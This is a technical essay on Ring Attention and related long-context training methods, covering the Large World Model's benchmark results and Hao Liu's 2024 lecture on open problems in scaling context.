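BPT still keeps every layer's output on the chip. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and 2²⁰ tokens (about a million), those outputs come to about 275 gigabytes. Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel (2023), in *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context*, spread the sequence over N chips, so that each holds one block of c = s/N tokens. Every layer then works as follows:

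1. Each chip computes attention between its own queries and the keys and values it currently holds, and adds the results to its running sums.
2. At the same time, it sends those keys and values to the next chip in the ring and receives a new block from the previous one.
3. After N rounds, every chip has seen every block of keys and values. It divides its two sums and applies the feedforward network to its own tokens.

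The blocks reach each chip in a different order, but the chip adds up their contributions, so the order doesn't affect the result. Each chip needs room for six blocks (its queries, its output, and the current and incoming keys and values), however long the sequence is.

The transfers cost no time if each one finishes before the computation that runs alongside it. Let F be the chip's speed in operations per second and B the bandwidth of the link in bytes per second. Comparing c queries with c keys takes 2hc² operations, because each of the h numbers needs a multiplication and an addition. Weighting the values takes another 2hc². The keys and values together are 2ch numbers, or 4ch bytes. The computation takes at least as long as the transfer when

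4hc²/F ≥ 4ch/B, which simplifies to c ≥ F/B

An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, and NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips in a server, carries 300 gigabytes per second. The block must therefore have at least 312 × 10¹² / (300 × 10⁹) = 1,040 tokens. With blocks of 4,096 tokens and h = 4,096, each round takes 0.88 milliseconds of computation and 0.22 milliseconds of transfer. InfiniBand, a slower network between servers, carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, which raises the minimum to about 25,000 tokens.

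The table shows some of the maximum context lengths that Liu and his co-authors measured, in thousands of tokens. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Hardware | Model parameters | BPT | Ring Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 A100s, NVLink | 7 billion | 32 | 256 |
| 32 A100s, InfiniBand | 7 billion | 128 | 4,096 |
| 512 TPUv4 chips | 3 billion | 32 | 16,384 |
| 512 TPUv4 chips | 30 billion | 8 | 2,048 |

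These are the longest sequences that fitted in memory, and most don't correspond to a finished model. The paper also mentions 30 million and 100 million tokens, both longer than any sequence in its table. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on contexts of up to 512,000 tokens, and they attributed this limit to their cloud budget. For the Agentic Transformer, increasing the number of attempts from 32 to 128 raised the average score only from 111.1 to 113.7, so BPT had already provided most of the benefit of longer sequences on those tasks.

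### Cost, precursors and idle chips

Ring Attention removes a memory limit, but the attention computation for one sequence still grows with the square of its length. Liu and his co-authors reply that the total amount of training text stays the same, so longer sequences also mean fewer of them. Going from length s₁ to s₂ then multiplies the training computation by (6h + s₂)/(6h + s₁), where h is the model's hidden size. Going from 4,096 tokens to 2²⁰ multiplies it by 37 for a 7-billion-parameter model and by 14 for a model as large as GPT-3, with h = 12,288. The arithmetic is correct, but a 37-fold increase is still a good reason to do most of the training on short sequences.

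Li, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Sequence Parallelism*, had already split a sequence over many chips and passed keys and values round a ring. Their method sends all the keys round first, stores the resulting scores, and then sends the values. Each chip must therefore store a score for each of its own tokens against every token in the sequence. With a million tokens on 64 chips, that takes about 34 gigabytes per chip for a single head. Liu and his co-authors, who cite this work, combined the ring with blockwise computation, which avoids storing the scores and lets the chips transfer data while they compute. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (2025), a survey, divides the credit similarly, attributing Ring Attention to Li's group and the better overlap of communication and computation to Liu's.

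A third problem affects language models in particular, because their tokens attend only to earlier ones. If each chip holds a continuous stretch of text, the chip with the opening tokens has no work to do when later keys arrive, while the chip with the last tokens needs every block. Every chip waits for the slowest, so the ring takes as long as it would if it computed every pair of tokens, although about half the pairs can be skipped.

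*Striped Attention* (Brandon, Nrusimha and colleagues, 2023) fixed this imbalance within weeks by assigning tokens to the chips in turn. With four chips, the first gets tokens 0, 4, 8 and so on, and the second gets 1, 5, 9 and so on. Each chip then computes about c²/2 pairs per round, whereas the busiest chip used to compute c². Training ran up to 1.45 times as fast on eight A100s with 256,000 tokens, and 1.65 times as fast on 16 TPUs with 786,000, compared with a theoretical limit of 2. A later variant, zigzag ring attention, also balances the work, by giving each chip one early and one late chunk of the text.

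### What large training runs use now

Developers who publish their methods split long sequences across chips, but not always with a ring. Meta considered the ring for Llama 3 and chose an all-gather, in which every chip collects all the keys and values before computing. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives two reasons. The all-gather handles irregular masks more easily, such as those that stop separate documents in one sequence from attending to each other. The wait for the keys and values is also negligible, because it grows in proportion to the sequence's length while computation grows with the square of the length.

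DeepSpeed-Ulysses, another 2023 alternative, has the chips exchange data so that each handles the whole sequence for some of the attention heads. This limits the number of chips to the number of heads, which can be small. Qwen3-235B, for example, has only 4 key-value heads, according to *Unleashing Scalable Context Parallelism for Foundation Models Pre-Training via FCP* (2026). Some systems therefore combine the two methods. *Untied Ulysses* (2026) describes one that uses Ulysses inside each server, where links are fast, and a ring between servers.

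Large models have used the ring too. According to *MiniMax-01* (2025), MiniMax trained its MiniMax-01 models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, on contexts of up to a million tokens. The 2025 survey credits the company with a version of Ring Attention for sequences of varying length. *Motif 3* (2026) uses a ring in layers where tokens attend only to a nearby window. It uses Ulysses in layers with full attention because ring variants with document masks had slowed training steps. *Long Context Pre-Training with Lighthouse Attention* (2026) uses the standard ring to pretrain on contexts of a million tokens with 32 Nvidia Blackwell chips.

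Outside developers have also used Liu's own code. *Scaling Context, Not Parameters* (2025) used it for a 7-billion-parameter model because Ulysses would have limited the number of chips they could use.

There is no public confirmation that Google, OpenAI or Anthropic trained their long-context models with Ring Attention. Google's Gemini 1.5 reached a million tokens in the same month as Liu's own model, and Liu had worked at Google part-time, but neither fact shows which method Google used.

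### The Large World Model

With the Large World Model (LWM), Liu tested whether a model could make use of a million tokens. He and Wilson Yan, who contributed equally, started from Meta's Llama 2, which had 7 billion parameters and a context of 4,096 tokens. They extended the context in five stages, to 32,000, 128,000, 256,000, 512,000 and finally a million tokens, using longer books from a collection called Books3 at each stage. Training in the five stages took about ten days and used 33.6 billion tokens, of which only 1.8 billion were at the million-token length. Llama marks a token's position by rotating its queries and keys, and at most stages Liu and colleagues slowed the rotation to suit the longer sequences.

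Conversations about whole books are rare, so they generated some. They cut books into chunks of 1,000 tokens and had a short-context model write a question and answer about each chunk. They joined neighbouring chunks into a long text and put the questions at the end, so that the long-context model had to find the right passage.

A second phase added images and video, at 256 tokens per frame. A million tokens hold about 4,000 frames, or a little over an hour at one frame per second. Most of this training was on short sequences. The first stage used 363 billion tokens in sequences of about a thousand, and the last used 0.4 billion in sequences of a million.

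The best-known result comes from a "needle in a haystack" test, which hides a sentence such as "The magic number for San Francisco is 2521233" in a long text and then asks for the number. LWM found it almost every time, anywhere in a million tokens. It did worse with more than one needle:

| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 needles, asked for 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
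| 4 needles, asked for 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 2 needles, asked for 2 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Finding one planted fact is a weak test of understanding. The question repeats the wording of the planted sentence, which is unrelated to the text around it, and the model doesn't have to combine it with other information. The score also depends heavily on the fine-tuning data. Accuracy was 31 percent when Liu and his co-authors fine-tuned only on ordinary chat, and 96 percent when their book questions made up 30 percent of the data. But with that mix, the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 5.8 to 4.6. The near-perfect result shows that the model can retrieve a fact from any part of its context after training on similar tasks, but not that it can follow the argument of a book.

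Results on other tasks were mixed. On questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, LWM scored 60.8, well above the 45.4 of Long-LLaVA, another 7-billion-parameter model, and not far below Gemini 1.5 Pro's 67.4. On single images it did much worse than LLaVA-1.5, scoring 44.8 to its 62.0 on the GQA test. Liu and colleagues blame the image encoder, which loses detail, and limited training on matching images to text. Extending the context to a million tokens also made the model slightly worse on short texts. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Llama 2 scored 0.39, the 256,000-token version 0.41 and the million-token version 0.35.

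LWM encodes each video frame separately, even when almost nothing has changed since the last one. The follow-up, ElasticTok, varies the number of tokens. During training, it drops a random number of tokens from the end of each block of four frames, which pushes the most important information into the first tokens. In use, it searches for the smallest number of tokens that keeps the error below a chosen limit. It needed 1.3 to 5 times fewer tokens than encoders with a fixed number, with the smallest reduction when the limit was strict. Quality improved with longer videos up to about 100 frames but declined at the full million tokens. Yan and colleagues suspect they trained too little at that length (200 steps). The search also takes extra computation, about 12 passes through the network per block in the version they used most.

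### His 2024 lecture on what should come next

Liu's slides for his guest lecture at Berkeley are the fullest public record of his views on the direction of the field. Liu (2024), in *Lecture 8*, quotes Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods that make use of computation win in the long run. He gives the cost of training as

C = 6ND(1 + s/6d)

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, s the context length and d the hidden size. He lists three ways to add compute: more tokens, a larger model and a larger context. Long context was a "major bottleneck", in his view, because agents, world models and large codebases all need it.

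The general claim about compute has held up well. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-Zero* that a trillion-parameter model learned to reason from fewer examples than a 104-billion-parameter one and reached a higher level of performance. Longer context is a less convincing use of compute. At a million tokens, the bracketed term in Liu's formula is about 44 for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the extra computation helps only if distant parts of the text are relevant to each other. Developers now want long context but put much of their effort into reducing the compute it requires.

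Liu also argued that relying on people to write reasoning examples wouldn't scale. In his slides, he cited an estimate that a 175-billion-parameter model would need 100 times more fine-tuning data to pass 80 percent on simple arithmetic word problems, and he called human feedback on each step of a solution "very expensive". Work by Tang and colleagues supports his view. They used no human-annotated reasoning, only RL on problems whose answers a program can check, and their model was competitive on seven mathematics benchmarks. Liu didn't propose this method in his slides, but he mentioned a program's debug messages as a possible source of feedback.

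The last slide lists three open problems. The first is to turn language models into world models that predict text, images and actions realistically and can converse about video. Conversation about live video has since become a common product feature. Prediction has also improved. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generated scenes that a user could move through in real time, but they stayed consistent for only a few minutes, far less than the hour of video that fits into LWM's context.

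The second problem is consistent reasoning. Liu complained that models had a "tape" of a million tokens but stopped thinking step by step after a hundred steps. Stopping too early is no longer the difficulty. After the first stage of RL, Tang and colleagues' model produced reasoning so long and repetitive that training became unstable, and they had to retrain the model on shortened versions of its own solutions.

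For the third problem, efficiency, Liu asked for an "exponentially more efficient" architecture or way of training. Progress has been large but not exponential. When a model generates text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache, which takes up a lot of memory at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into single entries and, in some layers, attends only to the most relevant ones. Its cache is about 2 percent of the size that a common design would need. To achieve this, the model gives up the exact attention between every pair of tokens that BPT and Ring Attention were designed to preserve.
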